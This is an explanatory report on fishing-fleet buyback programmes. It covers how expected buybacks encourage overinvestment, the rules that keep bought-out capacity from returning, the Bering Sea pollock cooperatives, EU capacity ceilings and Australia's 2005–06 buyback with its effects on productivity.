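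An owner whose old trawler loses $20,000 a year and has no scrap value would normally do best to stop fishing now. But suppose the owner thinks the government may offer $100,000 for the boat in three years. At 5 per cent interest, three years of losses have a present value of about $54,000 and the payment has a present value of about $86,000, so it pays to wait if the chance of the offer is above about 63 per cent. If the scheme goes ahead, the government pays for a boat that would otherwise have left the fleet three years earlier. The prospect of the buyback created this deadweight, and it also led to three more years of fishing on the stock.

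Waiting is much cheaper for people with idle licences. If the fee is $100 a year, keeping a licence for ten years costs about $770 in today's money. A one in four chance of selling it for $5,000 at the end would cover that, and $5,000 is roughly what the median bidder asked in Maryland's crab auction. The Maryland holders who refused to sell because they expected their licences to gain value may have expected a better offer from the state or a better market for crab. DePiper's survey doesn't separate the two.

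People who kept idle groundfish permits in New England through the boat buyback of 1995–98 got an offer a few years later, when NOAA Fisheries set out to buy permits alone. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* reports that the boats attached to the permits the agency bought were, on average, much smaller and less powerful than those in the boat buyback. So the agency rewarded people who had kept their permits, although many would probably have kept them anyway.

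### A government that says "never again"

A government could try to prevent all this by promising never to buy boats. If owners believed the promise, the fishery in the example would have 110 boats instead of 161 or 445. But once there is a surplus, managers struggle to enforce the catch limit, owners have debts they can't pay, and fishing towns ask for help. The government may well then decide to pay. Owners can foresee this, so they have little reason to believe the promise. Economists call this a time consistency problem, which arises when the best plan to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out later.

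The same problem appears wherever firms make investments they can't reverse. *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Hepburn, Helm and Mash, 2004) describes a government that sets a high carbon tax so that firms will build low-carbon plants. Once firms have built them, the government gains by cutting the tax, because voters like cheap energy. Firms that foresee the cut don't build the plants. Fishers who expect a buyback also base their decisions on what the government will want to do later, but they invest too much rather than too little.

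Hepburn and colleagues propose a remedy borrowed from monetary policy, where governments delegate decisions to a body with its own goals. This would be hard to copy in fisheries. A regulator can refuse to run a buyback, but it can't stop a legislature from funding one after a bad season. Much of the money for American buybacks came from Congress this way.

Transferable quotas look like a better answer, because an owner with a fixed share of the catch gains nothing from a second boat. Munro and Sumaila expect subsidies to do little harm in a fishery where quotas work well and managers firmly control the total catch. But in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative* (2007), Clark, Munro and colleagues concluded that replacing limited entry with quotas can't be relied on to fully remove the time consistency problem. They suggested managers may need to combine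 fishing rights with taxes.

In the earlier example, if the government introduces quotas with the buyback in year ten, they come too late to affect what owners built in years one to nine. The expected public money still draws in 51 extra boats. Owners may have a further reason to build and fish hard if they think officials will hand out quota according to past catches.

A levy on the owners who stay can recover the public money spent on a buyback. Suppose it recovers the whole cost. Each seller gets $500,000, which is what the boat was worth before. Buying 60 boats costs $30 million, so the 50 remaining owners hold a fishery worth $55 million minus the $30 million they must repay, or $500,000 a boat. Nobody gains by expecting such a buyback, so it attracts no extra boats. In a real fishery the remaining owners would gain a little, because fewer boats would need insurance, moorings and repairs.

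America's loan-financed buybacks come close to this design but are less strict in practice. In 2020 Congress had the principal of the Pacific trawlers' loan cut, which gave other borrowers a reason to think the public might pay part of their debt too. A levy has its own time consistency problem if owners expect the government to forgive it.

### Rounds that gave owners reason to expect another

Governments have seldom stopped at one buyback. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* lists repeated rounds in British Columbia, Taiwan, Texas and Norway, and several of the schemes already described were also one of a series:

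| Fishery or programme | Rounds |
|---|---|
| European Union | Scrapping aid under the guidance programmes to 2002, and again from the European Fisheries Fund of 2007–13 |
| British Columbia, salmon | Five buybacks, including one in 1972 and one in 1998–2000 |
| Washington State, salmon | Three between 1976 and 1986, then more in 1995–96 and 1998 |
| Taiwan, offshore fleet | 1991–95 and 2000–04 |
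| Texas, bay and bait shrimp | 12 rounds of licence purchases in about a decade from 1996 |
| New England, groundfish | Boats in 1995–98, then permits |
| Australia, South East Trawl | 1997, 2005–06 and 2022–23 |

These records show that owners had reason to expect further payments, but not that they acted on that expectation. A fishery may need a second buyback because boats became more powerful or the stock declined, even if nobody built a boat hoping to be bought out.

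The time between rounds also matters. At a 10 per cent discount rate, an owner who stayed in Australia's South East Trawl Fishery in 1997 would have valued a payment eight years away at 47 per cent of its face value, and one 25 years away at 9 per cent. The prospect of the 2022–23 round can't have much affected anyone's plans in 1997. In Washington, the rounds of the 1990s were only two or three years apart, and an owner could easily have waited for the next.

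Texas is a special case because its buyback rounds were part of one continuing programme, with a calculated maximum price for each licence. A licence holder could be fairly sure of another round but had no reason to expect a windfall.

Owners may also hold out for a better price within a single scheme. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* warns that the buyback price can become a minimum price in the second-hand market. In Taiwan, the price offered in the initial rounds may have been too low to attract enough sellers. The government later offered more, so owners who had held out did better than those who sold at once. In British Columbia, however, the committee that ran the 1998–2000 buyback is thought to have retired far more seine boats, at a lower cost, by buying in several rounds than it could have in one. A buyer may therefore gain more from what it learns over several rounds than it loses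 when sellers hold out.

*Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* suggests that an agency could announce in advance that its offer will fall with each round. This would give owners a reason to sell early, but only if they believed the announcement. They might doubt it, because an agency that has bought few boats by the third round has the same reason to raise its price as Taiwan had.

Age limits are easier to enforce. Denmark paid only for boats at least ten years old, and Taiwan's first scheme bought only boats older than 12. An owner who builds a boat in order to sell it to the government must then wait years to be paid. At a 10 per cent discount rate, a dollar paid 12 years from now is worth 32 cents today, and a dollar paid 20 years from now is worth 15 cents. But a strict age limit means more of the money goes to worn-out boats, many of which would soon have stopped fishing anyway.

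Repeated rounds also weaken tests of past activity. The New England buyback judged boats on earnings from before it began, so most owners probably had little chance to adjust their fishing to the test. After a first round, owners know what record the agency wants and can build it by fishing harder during any later test period.

Even so, some economists defend continuing programmes. Squires and colleagues consider an ongoing buyback, combined with limited entry and limits on each vessel's capacity, one of the few tools available when fleets from several countries share a stock. Where governments can't agree on quotas or enforce them, a buyback that owners expect may be the only way to reduce capacity.

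### What owners and banks did

The most direct evidence comes from a 1999 study of EU scrapping aid by two Danish economists, Jørgensen and Jensen. According to Munro and Sumaila, the study found that the aid stimulated investment in boats, partly because it led banks to offer buyers more generous credit. The results matched those of an earlier Danish and Dutch study.

The credit effect depends on what a bank that lends against a boat could recover if the owner stopped paying. Suppose a boat that cost €1 million would fetch €300,000 second-hand, but the government pays €500,000 to scrap boats of that size. The bank can safely lend more, because the owner can repay €500,000 out of the scrapping aid. This holds even if the owner doesn't plan to sell. Several EU governments published scales of payment by tonnage, so a bank could have looked up the amount. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* makes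 the related point that a buyback can signal to owners that losses in the industry will always be limited, which encourages cautious people to invest more than they otherwise would.

It is less clear how much of this Jørgensen and Jensen observed. Munro and Sumaila call the study empirical, but Munro and Clark say its argument that decommissioning schemes tend to destabilise a fishery is based on a simulation model. A simulation shows what would happen if owners and banks responded as the modellers assumed. The finding about bank credit supports the assumption that lenders consider scrapping aid, but it doesn't show how many extra boats the aid led to.

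In Europe it would be hard to isolate how much investment came from expecting a buyout, because governments were also paying for new investment. By Munro and Sumaila's figures for 1997, EU countries spent about $154 million on scrapping boats and retiring licences in their North Atlantic fisheries, and another $83 million on investing in and modernising boats and gear. Spain alone spent $98 million on scrapping and licences and $40 million on investment and modernising. An owner who ordered a boat that year may have been counting on the scrapping aid or responding to the building grant. *Role of Subsidies in EU Fleet Capacity Management*, which uses the Danish fleet as its example, lists both kinds of payment among the reasons two decades of EU programmes did so little for fish stocks, though it accepts that recorded capacity fell.

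Econometric studies of fishing investment mostly don't address whether owners buy boats, or keep them longer, because they expect a buyback. Le Floc'h analysed the investment decisions of a sample of French Atlantic fishing firms from 1994 to 2004, allowing for economic conditions, public policy and the stage of the skipper's career. Decommissioning in the 1990s had a strong effect on the value of the fleet. But France was already paying owners to scrap boats in 1991, so the data include no years before owners had seen a scheme. Tidd, Hutton and colleagues (2011), in *Exit and entry of fishing vessels*, studied why English beam trawlers joined or left the North Sea fleet, and they name decommissioning grants as one encouragement to leave. That is the intended effect of a grant already on offer, and it doesn't show what owners did in expectation of one.

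*Investment Behaviour and Capacity Adjustment in Fisheries*, a survey of the literature, found extensive theory about how much capital a fishery should have but fairly limited empirical work. Estimates of the size of the anticipation effect therefore come mainly from models. The figures of 445 or 161 boats depend on the models' assumptions and are not forecasts for a real fleet.

The Norwegian owners reportedly shelved a self-financed buyback, but they didn't build more boats. In the worked example, an owner's boat is worth $500,000 if the industry pays for the buyback and $1.1 million if the government does, so a plan like theirs might lapse once public money appears. But the evidence is anecdotal, and nobody knows whether the owners would have gone through with their plan.

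Rögnvaldur Hannesson made the main counterargument in a paper published by FAO, using the history of Norwegian fisheries to argue that specific, temporary subsidies can reduce excess capacity in controlled fisheries. Control over entry stops owners from adding boats, and a subsidy that really is temporary leaves them no later payment to wait for. Hannesson's disagreement with Clark, Munro and Sumaila is largely about whether a government can convince owners that a subsidy is temporary. Norway ran several rounds of buybacks for different types of boat.

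Licence prices might offer a clearer test than boat orders, since they should rise as soon as owners expect a payment. Part of the rise in licence prices after the South East Trawl buyback of 1997 may reflect hopes of another buyback, but the prospect of better fishing would also have raised them. To separate these two causes, a researcher would need a case in which a government unexpectedly cancelled a buyback while the outlook for fish stocks and fish prices stayed the same.

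## Rules that kept bought-out capacity from returning

An agency can attach conditions to the money it pays a seller, but much of the capacity that comes back belongs to people it never paid, such as holders of idle permits and owners who stay and buy better boats. The buybacks whose cuts lasted therefore combined conditions on the seller with rules for everyone else in the fishery.

### What each rule blocks

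| Rule | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the fishery to new licences | Newcomers | Holders of idle licences |
| Cancelling idle licences | Revived boats | Working owners who fish harder |
| Tying the licence to the boat | Sellers who put their old licence on another boat | Sellers who buy a different licensed boat |
| Scrapping the boat | The boat's move to another fishery or country | The seller's next purchase |
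| Barring the seller from fishing | Returning sellers | Idle licences and other owners |
| Limits on catches in other fisheries | Spillover onto neighbouring stocks | Return to the original fishery |
| Replacement rules | Bigger boats in place of old ones | Better equipment in a hull of the same size |
| Catch shares | The race to fish | Fishers outside the share system |

Each rule has a cost. If the licence is tied to the boat, the agency has to buy both, along with the boat's licences for other fisheries. Suppose a hull is worth $200,000, its shrimp licence $100,000 and its crab licence $80,000. Buying only the shrimp licence would cost $100,000, but the owner could then fish harder for crab. Buying everything would cost $380,000 and also remove the boat from the crab fishery.

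An agency that scraps a boat gives up its resale value. If it keeps boats to sell later, it must pay for their upkeep, and some may sink or lose value before it finds buyers. Squires and colleagues add that if agencies don't scrap the boats, second-hand prices may fall, making it cheaper for others to start fishing.

Replacement rules try to hold the fleet's size steady while owners renew their boats. In British Columbia's salmon troll fishery, an owner who wanted a larger boat also had to buy a second licensed boat, and its tonnage plus that of the owner's current boat had to at least equal the new boat's. The owner of a 20-ton boat who wanted a 35-ton one would have had to buy a licensed boat of at least 15 tons. The rule did not restrict sonar or better nets.

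Control of the market can sometimes stop foreign fleets from expanding on a shared stock, which national rules can't do. Japan is the main market for sashimi-grade tuna, and a longliner that can't sell there would struggle to make a profit. Japan and an organisation of tuna fishers bought out high-seas tuna longliners. Squires and colleagues thought this buyout worked better than Italy's swordfish scheme, although some outside fleets still expanded.

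### Nine factory trawlers in the Bering Sea

The Bering Sea pollock fishery, off Alaska, is the largest in the United States by weight. Factory trawlers, which catch fish and process them on board, share it with smaller boats that deliver to plants on shore or to processing ships. In October 1998 Congress passed the *American Fisheries Act* (1998), which required the government to buy nine of the 30 factory trawlers. The nine cost $90.2 million. GAO reported that they had caught about 113,000 tonnes of pollock in the 1998 season, roughly 10 per cent of the fishery's total.

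To be paid, the owners of eight of the boats had to certify that they would scrap them by the end of 2000 and not fish with them in the meantime. The ninth boat could fish abroad, but its owner had to certify that neither he nor any buyer meant to use it outside US waters on stocks that also live inside them. If an owner broke these terms, the government could suspend the federal permits of every other boat in which that owner held a stake, so an owner with several boats risked losing far more than the price of one trawler.

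The Act also extinguished the nine boats' catch histories for every federal fishery, present and future. Managers often hand out new permits or quota according to past catches, so a seller who kept a boat's history could have claimed a new right to fish years later.

The Act closed entry almost completely. It named 20 other factory trawlers that could keep fishing for pollock. An unnamed trawler qualified only if it had caught more than 2,000 tonnes in 1997, and all such boats together could take no more than half a per cent of the factory trawlers' allocation. These rules left 21 boats eligible. In New England, 62 idle boats had begun catching groundfish after the buyback, but idle trawlers could not enter the pollock fishery in the same way because they had no unused permits.

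Congress also limited spillover into the other groundfish fisheries of the Bering Sea by capping the remaining trawlers' share of the catch there. The cap equalled the share that those trawlers and the nine bought-out boats had together taken from 1995 to 1997, so the boats that stayed could take over everything the nine used to catch there. The rule protected other fishers from an influx of pollock boats, but it did not reduce fishing on those stocks.

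Most of the money came from fishers. Of the $90.2 million, $75 million was a federal loan, which the boats delivering to shore plants repaid through a fee of 0.6 cents per pound of pollock (about $13 a tonne). Congress set the fee in the Act and waived the ordinary rules for such loans. NOAA Fisheries' *American Fisheries Act Pollock Buyback Program* records that fishers began paying in February 2000 at a fixed interest rate of 7.09 per cent and cleared the debt in February 2020, ten years early, after paying $147.3 million, almost half of it interest. The remaining factory trawlers, which had lost nine direct competitors, did not pay this fee.

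### Trawlers that stayed in port

The Act then changed how the remaining boats competed. It set aside 10 per cent of the pollock catch limit for a programme that supports communities in western Alaska, and a further allowance for pollock that other fisheries catch by accident. It gave 50 per cent of the rest to boats delivering to shore plants, 40 per cent to the factory-trawler fleet and 10 per cent to boats delivering to processing ships. It also set out how owners in each group could form a cooperative and divide their allocation by contract.

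The factory-trawler owners formed their cooperative in time for the 1999 season. Each company now knew how much pollock it could catch, and the members left four of their 21 trawlers in port. The other 17 still caught the whole allocation. Counting the nine that the government bought, at least 13 of the original 30 trawlers were not needed to take the remaining catch. The comparison is not exact, because the American Fisheries Act also changed how it divided the catch between the fleets.

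An owner may agree to tie up a boat if leasing out its share of the catch earns more than fishing. Suppose a trawler holds the right to catch 15,000 tonnes of pollock, which sells for $1,000 a tonne and costs $600 a tonne to catch and process. Sending the boat out for the season costs another $5 million for crew, insurance and repairs, so the owner clears $1 million by fishing. A second trawler has time to spare and can catch the same fish for $600 a tonne, so its owner would pay up to $400 a tonne for the right. At $300, the first owner earns $4.5 million by staying in port and the second gains $1.5 million. Together they are $5 million better off because they avoid the first trawler's season costs. This deal is impossible in a race to fish, because owners have no individual shares to lease.

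The public therefore paid nothing to idle the four boats, and their owners kept their shares of the catch, whereas the owners of the nine had sold theirs. Congress did offer an incentive to form the cooperative. If the factory-trawler owners filed a contract, $5 million would go to the owners of five named trawlers among those that stayed. Otherwise, the government would divide the money among all the eligible boats in that part of the fishery. The payment did not depend on tying up any boat.

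Northern Economics' *American Fisheries Act Program Review* (2017), prepared for the council that manages the fishery, covers the cooperatives through 2015. Between 2007 and 2009, the factory trawler cooperative's allocation, including fish it leased from other boats, fell from 488,600 tonnes to 280,800 because surveys showed fewer pollock. The number of active factory trawlers dropped to 14 in 2009, as some members paid others to catch their fish. If the boats had been racing for a shared quota, each would have had reason to go out and compete for the smaller catch.

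Seven smaller boats had the right to catch pollock for the factory trawlers, and their owners held at least 8.5 per cent of the trawler sector's allocation. From 2000 to 2015 the owners leased or sold this share to the trawlers every year, except for a small amount that the boats caught in 2008. In effect, the trawler companies ran a private buyback each season.

Boats tied up in this way are still latent capacity, since their owners may send them out again. But an extra boat brings its owner no extra fish, so the owner has little reason to send it out unless the cooperative breaks down or the catch limit rises. To prevent a breakdown, the contracts require a member who catches too much to pay damages set at a multiple of the fish's value. The Act also requires managers to publish each boat's catch.

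Fixed shares also made strict replacement rules less necessary. The Act at first allowed few replacements, which kept ageing boats in service. In 2010 Congress let owners rebuild or replace them to improve safety and save fuel. The old boat loses its right to fish in US waters unless it replaces another eligible boat. A more powerful trawler can still compete harder in fisheries without shares, so the council may recommend size limits.

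### The payment or the catch right

The Act bought boats, closed entry and divided the catch at the same time, so it is unclear from the pollock fishery alone which of these kept capacity from returning. GAO credited the closed entry for part of the result and the cooperative for removing the incentive to build. NOAA Fisheries officials told GAO that the buyback had made the cooperative easier to set up, because fewer boat owners had to agree.

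The groundfish trawl fishery off the US Pacific coast had a similar history. Before a 2003 buyback of 91 vessels, the industry made little or no profit, and owners struggled to pay their mortgages. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* reports that the buyback raised profits for those who stayed, and that this smaller and more committed group then began to design a programme of transferable quotas, which "would have been unimaginable" before the buyback. The quota programme began in 2011, so the industry spent about seven years with fewer boats and no individual shares.

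The chapter bases this account on what two people said in 2005, when the quotas were still a plan. Other things, including the rules that protected depleted rockfish, may also have pushed the trawlers towards quotas. The mechanism is still plausible, because people who are losing money and fear being forced out rarely agree on how to divide a catch. Australia's 1997 payments, which ended the lawsuits in the South East Trawl Fishery, removed a similar obstacle.

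Denmark relied on transferable quotas and spent little public money on scrapping. Its fleet shrank by 27 per cent, from 107,578 gross tonnes in 2003 to 78,821 in 2009. That is about 5 per cent a year, more than twice as fast as recorded capacity had been falling in the wider Union. Even if Danish boats gained 3 per cent a year in catching power, the 2009 fleet could catch about an eighth less than the 2003 fleet. According to the European Court of Auditors, Denmark reported that its capacity was largely in balance with the fish available.

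The Danish authorities made that judgement themselves. High fuel prices in 2008 would have driven out some boats even without quotas. A quota system doesn't put conditions on the boat, so an owner who sells a quota share can still sell the hull to a fisher abroad. The full cut therefore counts for Denmark, but some of the capacity may have moved to stocks elsewhere.

The Court of Auditors looked at Norway because it shares fish stocks with the Union and catches about half as much fish as the whole EU fleet. Norway adjusted its fleet by letting owners transfer fishing licences, while the Union relied on capacity ceilings and scrapping aid. Under such a scheme, an owner can buy a second boat's licence, fish both allowances with one boat, and pay for the purchase from the savings. Norway had also run publicly funded buybacks, so its results don't isolate the effect of transfers.

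A transfer between owners avoids two of the leaks. Taxpayers don't pay for a boat that was about to retire, because the buyer is another fisher, who has good reason to check what the licence is worth. Idle licences still matter, because selling an unused catch allowance to an active owner can raise the total catch if the catch limit leaves room.

On this evidence, catch rights did more than payments to keep capacity out. With catch rights, Denmark cut its fleet quickly and paid little scrapping aid. New England paid for 79 boats without giving anyone a share of the catch, and some of the capacity was back within three years. Payments seem most useful for getting catch rights adopted, because they compensate people who would otherwise block the change and leave fewer parties to negotiate. That is a good reason to pay once, shortly before or together with the new rights, but a weak reason to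 keep paying in a fishery where nobody intends to allocate them.

The successes also come from fisheries where the catch was easier to divide. Twenty-one large trawlers that fish mainly for one species can agree within a season on how to share it. New England had 1,763 permits and a mixture of species, which makes quotas hard to manage. A boat with haddock quota left but no cod quota can't easily avoid catching cod, so it must stop early, lease more cod quota or throw the cod back.

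### Who loses when the catch becomes a right

Quotas keep capacity out partly by concentrating the catch, and critics object to that concentration. Congress capped any one company's share of the pollock catch at 17.5 per cent, and counted two firms as one if either held 10 per cent of the other. Six companies could therefore still hold the entire fishery. The cap does sometimes limit companies. In 2008 American Seafoods, a trawler company, needed another boat to catch part of its quota to stay under the limit. That was the only year in which one of the seven smaller boats fished its own quota.

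Among the boats that deliver to shore plants, the number active fell from 87 in 2004 and 2005 to 76 in 2012, and the catch became unevenly divided. In one cooperative, the top third of members caught 71 per cent of the fish in 2005 and the bottom third caught 2 per cent. In another, the top third averaged 51 per cent over several years and the bottom third 18 per cent. A low catch doesn't necessarily mean a low income, since an owner may have leased the catch rights to someone else. Northern Economics found that consolidation had since levelled off.

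Boats may also lose bargaining power. A shore-based cooperative forms around a single processing plant, and its members must deliver at least 90 per cent of their pollock there. A boat generally has to spend a year outside the cooperatives before it can join another plant's. These rules protect the plants and the towns that depend on them, but they make it harder for a skipper to sell to whoever pays most. Four companies own all eight plants.

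An owner who ties up a trawler can still earn income by leasing out its quota, but the crew have no share to lease and must look for work on another boat. Most buybacks also give crews nothing, because they pay only the owner of the vessel or licence. Italy's first buyback of clam dredgers was an exception, paying €130,000 for each boat withdrawn and €6,500 to each crew member who gave up dredging.

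Ports lose business when boats leave or land their fish elsewhere. The pollock law requires cooperatives to pay Alaska the landing taxes it would have collected on any fish they land outside the state, and the 10 per cent set aside for western Alaska gives communities there a stake in the fishery. These rules soften the effect of quotas on particular places while still letting the fleet shrink. They also make the shares less valuable to their holders, which somewhat reduces the saving that pays for idle boats.

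### Ceilings above the European fleet

The European Union caps the tonnage and engine power of each member country's fleet. When an owner scraps a boat with public aid, the country's ceiling falls by the same amount, so in theory no one can replace the scrapped capacity.

The rule can leave room for a fleet to grow again after a buyback. Suppose a country has a fleet of 100 units and a ceiling of 100. Owners scrap 10 units with aid, so the fleet and the ceiling both fall to 90. Over the next few years, another 8 units leave without aid because of fuel prices or retirement. The fleet is now 82, but the ceiling is still 90. If fishing improves, perhaps because of the buyback, the government can let 8 units back in without breaking any rule, since none of them counts as a replacement for the 10 it paid to scrap.

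By the end of 2009 the EU fleet was 198,000 gross tonnes, or 10 per cent, below its ceiling. That was more than enough room for all the capacity that had left EU fleets since the start of 2007 to return. A second set of limits, called reference levels, was 565,000 tonnes above the fleet. The Court of Auditors found that the limits no longer effectively restricted what governments did. It did not find that governments had used the room, and the fleet was still shrinking. A ceiling well above the fleet does no harm while fishing pays badly, but it leaves room for capacity to return when fishing pays better.

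In principle, a simple way to close the gap would be to lower the ceiling whenever a boat leaves, with or without aid. But an owner who retired without aid would then have no capacity to sell or pass on, and governments would lose room under the ceiling that they may want for younger fishers or safer boats.

The Court also criticised unclear rules about fishing rights. EU law required governments to withdraw the licence and authorisations of a boat scrapped with aid, while the yearly rules on catch limits let them reassign some of its rights. A country's quota doesn't shrink when its fleet does, so other boats will catch the fish. Scotland's 2010 scheme required owners who took the money to transfer their rights to other boats. This leaves fewer boats with more fish each, which improves their earnings but doesn't reduce the catch.

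### Conditions on buybacks today

The Union has since tightened its buyback terms. Under the 2021 regulation for its current fund, the European Maritime, Fisheries and Aquaculture Fund, a government may pay an owner to stop fishing only if the boat belongs to a part of the fleet with too much capacity and the payment is part of an action plan. The boat must have fished for at least 90 days in each of the two previous calendar years. The owner must scrap it or refit it for other work, and may not register another fishing boat for five years. The government withdraws the boat's licence and permanently removes its capacity from the register. The five-year ban would have stopped the New England sellers who bought another boat with the proceeds. It does not apply to owners who were never paid, and the national capacity ceilings are still higher than the fleets' actual capacity.

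In the United States, GAO recommended in 2000 that every future buyback restrict sellers' access to any fishery with too much capacity, restrict unused permits, reduce the incentive to add capacity, and set measures for judging the results. The Department of Commerce broadly agreed, but it distinguished buybacks meant to cut capacity from those meant as disaster relief, which it said could meet their aim without a lasting cut. GAO answered that money spent on fishing capacity should bring long-term benefits regardless of which law authorizes it. It said that if disaster relief leaves an oversized fleet in place, fishers will keep racing for fewer fish.

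American law has kept that distinction. For buybacks meant to cut capacity, the main fishery act requires a management plan that prevents others from replacing what the government buys, by halting new entry and limiting boat upgrades. Sellers must also give up any claim to a future permit based on the boat or permit they sold. For disaster buybacks, the best-known condition is that the boat sold never fish again anywhere. This prevents moves like those of Washington's salmon boats to Oregon and Alaska, but it doesn't stop other owners from using their idle permits.

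The World Trade Organization restricts only some fishing subsidies. Its Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which took effect in September 2025, bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing on overfished stocks and for fishing on the unregulated high seas. Governments may still subsidise fishing on an overfished stock if the subsidy or other measures serve to rebuild it. Members left subsidies that add to capacity in general for a second agreement, which ministers failed to settle in Abu Dhabi in early 2024. The first agreement lapses four years after it took effect unless members adopt fuller rules by then or decide to keep it.

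## Effects on profits and fish stocks

A buyback that leaks can still do some good. In the worked example at the start, the government paid for 20 units of capacity and got a lasting cut of 11, which makes the fleet cheaper to run. If a catch limit holds the total catch steady, profits rise for the fishers who stay, but the fish stock does not benefit directly. The stock grows only if the fleet kills fewer fish, which happens if managers also cut the limit or if no limit was holding the fleet back before.

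### Australia's Securing our Fishing Future

In November 2005 the Australian government announced Securing our Fishing Future, a A$220 million package for the fisheries it manages, most of which lie more than three nautical miles offshore. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the Buyback Component of the Securing our Fishing Future* (2009), up to A$149 million was for buying fishing concessions, the rights and permits that let a boat fish, and another A$50 million was for grants to people and businesses that lost out. The regulator, AFMA, received A$21 million, mostly to replace the levies departing owners would no longer pay.

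The fisheries department, DAFF, held two rounds of tenders in 2006, aimed at four fisheries with overfished or threatened stocks. Owners named one price for everything they offered, which often included concessions in several fisheries. Government economists wrote a program to find the combination of tenders that would retire the most concessions for the money. DAFF accepted 292 of the 875 tenders, at prices from A$6,000 to A$9.6 million, and spent A$148.7 million. It bought more than 550 concessions, about a third of the total in national fisheries.

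| Fishery | Planned cut in concessions | What DAFF bought |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern tuna and billfish | 30 per cent | 99 of 218 longline permits and 112 of 230 permits for smaller line gear |
| Northern prawn | 25 per cent | 43 boat rights (45 per cent) and 34 per cent of the rights to use nets |
| Southern and eastern scalefish and shark | About 50 per cent | 59 trawl boat rights (half), plus rights for 26 gillnet, 63 scalefish hook and 17 shark boats |
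| Bass Strait scallops | 80 per cent | 22 of the 122 licence packages it wanted |

The scallop purchase failed because owners asked for an average of A$286,000 a package in the first round, while DAFF was willing to pay an average of A$39,000 because dredging had depleted the beds. The minister closed the fishery in 2006 for at least three years, which protected the remaining scallops without any purchase. But the planned cut implies a total of about 150 packages, so roughly 130 were still privately owned as the fishery prepared to reopen in 2009.

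The audit gave no figure for how many of the 550 concessions had been idle. In the tuna fishery, the fleet never exceeded 160 boats, according to a chart in *Productivity analysis of key Commonwealth fisheries* (Stephan and Vieira 2013), a study by the government's research bureau. So even if every boat was a longliner, at least 58 of the 218 longline permits were unused before the buyback. In the northern prawn fishery, the number of boats fell by 43 per cent, close to the 45 per cent cut in boat rights, so DAFF probably bought mostly working capacity there.

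Sellers could also keep fishing with other concessions they held. Of 19 operators in the gillnet, hook and trap sector who took part in the buyback, four were still fishing there in 2007–08.

### The catch rules that came with the money

On the day the government announced the package, AFMA announced further cuts in allowable catch and fishing effort for 2006, according to a ministers' statement republished by Pick-upau, a Brazilian environmental group. Three weeks later the fisheries minister formally directed AFMA to halt overfishing and allow depleted stocks to recover. In 2007 the government adopted a Harvest Strategy Policy, under which AFMA was to aim for the stock size that gives the maximum economic yield, the largest gap between what the catch earns and what it costs to take.

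Managers applied these rules at different speeds. In the trawl fishery, which already had transferable quotas, AFMA greatly reduced the limits for orange roughy, blue warehou and eastern gemfish. The tuna fishery had no overall limit on effort until November 2009, when AFMA set one of 12 million hooks over 16 months. Transferable catch quotas replaced the hook limit in March 2011.

Owners in the prawn fishery could take part in the buyback only because they had unanimously agreed to move to catch limits from 2008. In 2009 managers were still limiting nets and seasons instead, and the Australian National Audit Office warned that fishers could erode the buyback's gains by using more efficient gear.

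AFMA reversed part of the cut in prawn gear. Each right to use nets allows a certain length of headrope, the line along the top of a trawl's mouth. In 2008, with fewer boats in the fishery and new results from its model of the stock, AFMA raised the allowance by 33 per cent. The buyback had left 66 per cent of the net rights, so the permitted length of headrope rose to about 88 per cent of its level before the buyback, a cut of 12 per cent instead of 34. (This ignores a 2006 change in how managers defined a unit of headrope.) If the stock could support the extra fishing, this was sensible management, and the owners who stayed could use bigger nets without paying for more boats. But it means that taxpayers paid partly for a more profitable fleet, not only for less fishing.

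### Profit and productivity afterwards

The government's economists published an official evaluation in 2010. FiskerForum's *Commonwealth fisheries on up front* (2010) reports that the evaluation found improved profitability in three key fisheries and lower catching costs in all the target fisheries studied. Paul Morris, deputy head of the research bureau, added that good management could achieve much of what buybacks achieve.

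The tuna fishery's finances improved, but it still lost money. *Management changes and vessel-level technical efficiency* (New, 2012) reports that its losses before management costs fell from A$7.4 million in 2006–07 to A$3.3 million in 2007–08 and A$1.5 million in 2008–09. With management costs included, the 2008–09 loss was A$4.5 million. The fishery had lost money in every surveyed year since 2001–02, largely because swordfish had become scarce. AFMA found in an early check that the average catch per boat had risen after the buyback, but it attributed this mainly to boats switching to albacore, a cheaper tuna.

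Changes in fish prices and fuel costs can hide a buyback's effect on profit. Stephan and Vieira avoided much of this problem by studying productivity, the amount of fish a fleet lands for the labour, fuel, repairs and capital it uses. They combined the species into one index of output and the inputs into another, using prices only as weights. If fuel doubles in price and nothing else changes, profit falls but productivity stays the same. High fuel prices can still raise productivity indirectly, by driving out the least efficient boats.

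A fleet also looks more productive when fish are plentiful. Where they had estimates of the stocks, Stephan and Vieira corrected for this by dividing the productivity index by an index of the stock. If boats land 32 per cent more for the same inputs but the stock has grown by 20 per cent, productivity has really risen by 10 per cent (1.32 ÷ 1.20). The correction matters a good deal:

| Fishery | Yearly productivity growth | After correcting for stocks | Period of corrected figure |
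|---|---|---|---|
| Trawl (otter trawlers) | About 6 per cent | 10 per cent | 1996–97 to 2010–11 |
| Gillnet, hook and trap | 2 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 1998–99 to 2008–09 |
| Northern prawn, tiger prawn season | 7 per cent | 3 per cent | 1999–2000 to 2009–10 |
| Northern prawn, banana prawn season | 15 per cent | No stock estimate | |
| Eastern tuna and billfish | 6.7 per cent | No stock estimate | |

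The trawl figure rises because fish became scarcer, which makes the boats' catch a better performance. The large gain for banana prawns probably came mostly from favourable weather and sea conditions, which produced more prawns.

These are averages over a decade or more and include years before the buyback. Stephan and Vieira found that growth was generally fastest after the buyback, but the timing only partly matches it. Tuna boats' productivity began to climb in 2003–04, when losses were already driving owners out. The trawl fleet shrank by 37 per cent between 2003–04 and 2006–07, mostly before DAFF paid anyone. In the tiger prawn season, the fast growth starts from 2004–05, when the catch halved, so almost any later year would look good by comparison.

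The Torres Strait prawn fishery, between Australia and Papua New Guinea, was outside the national package. Its productivity rose by 4.8 per cent a year between 1993–94 and 2007–08, and grew fastest after 2000–01. It is of limited use as a comparison because it had its own licence surrender in 2005–06 and a large cut in fishing effort, and its tiger prawns were becoming more plentiful.

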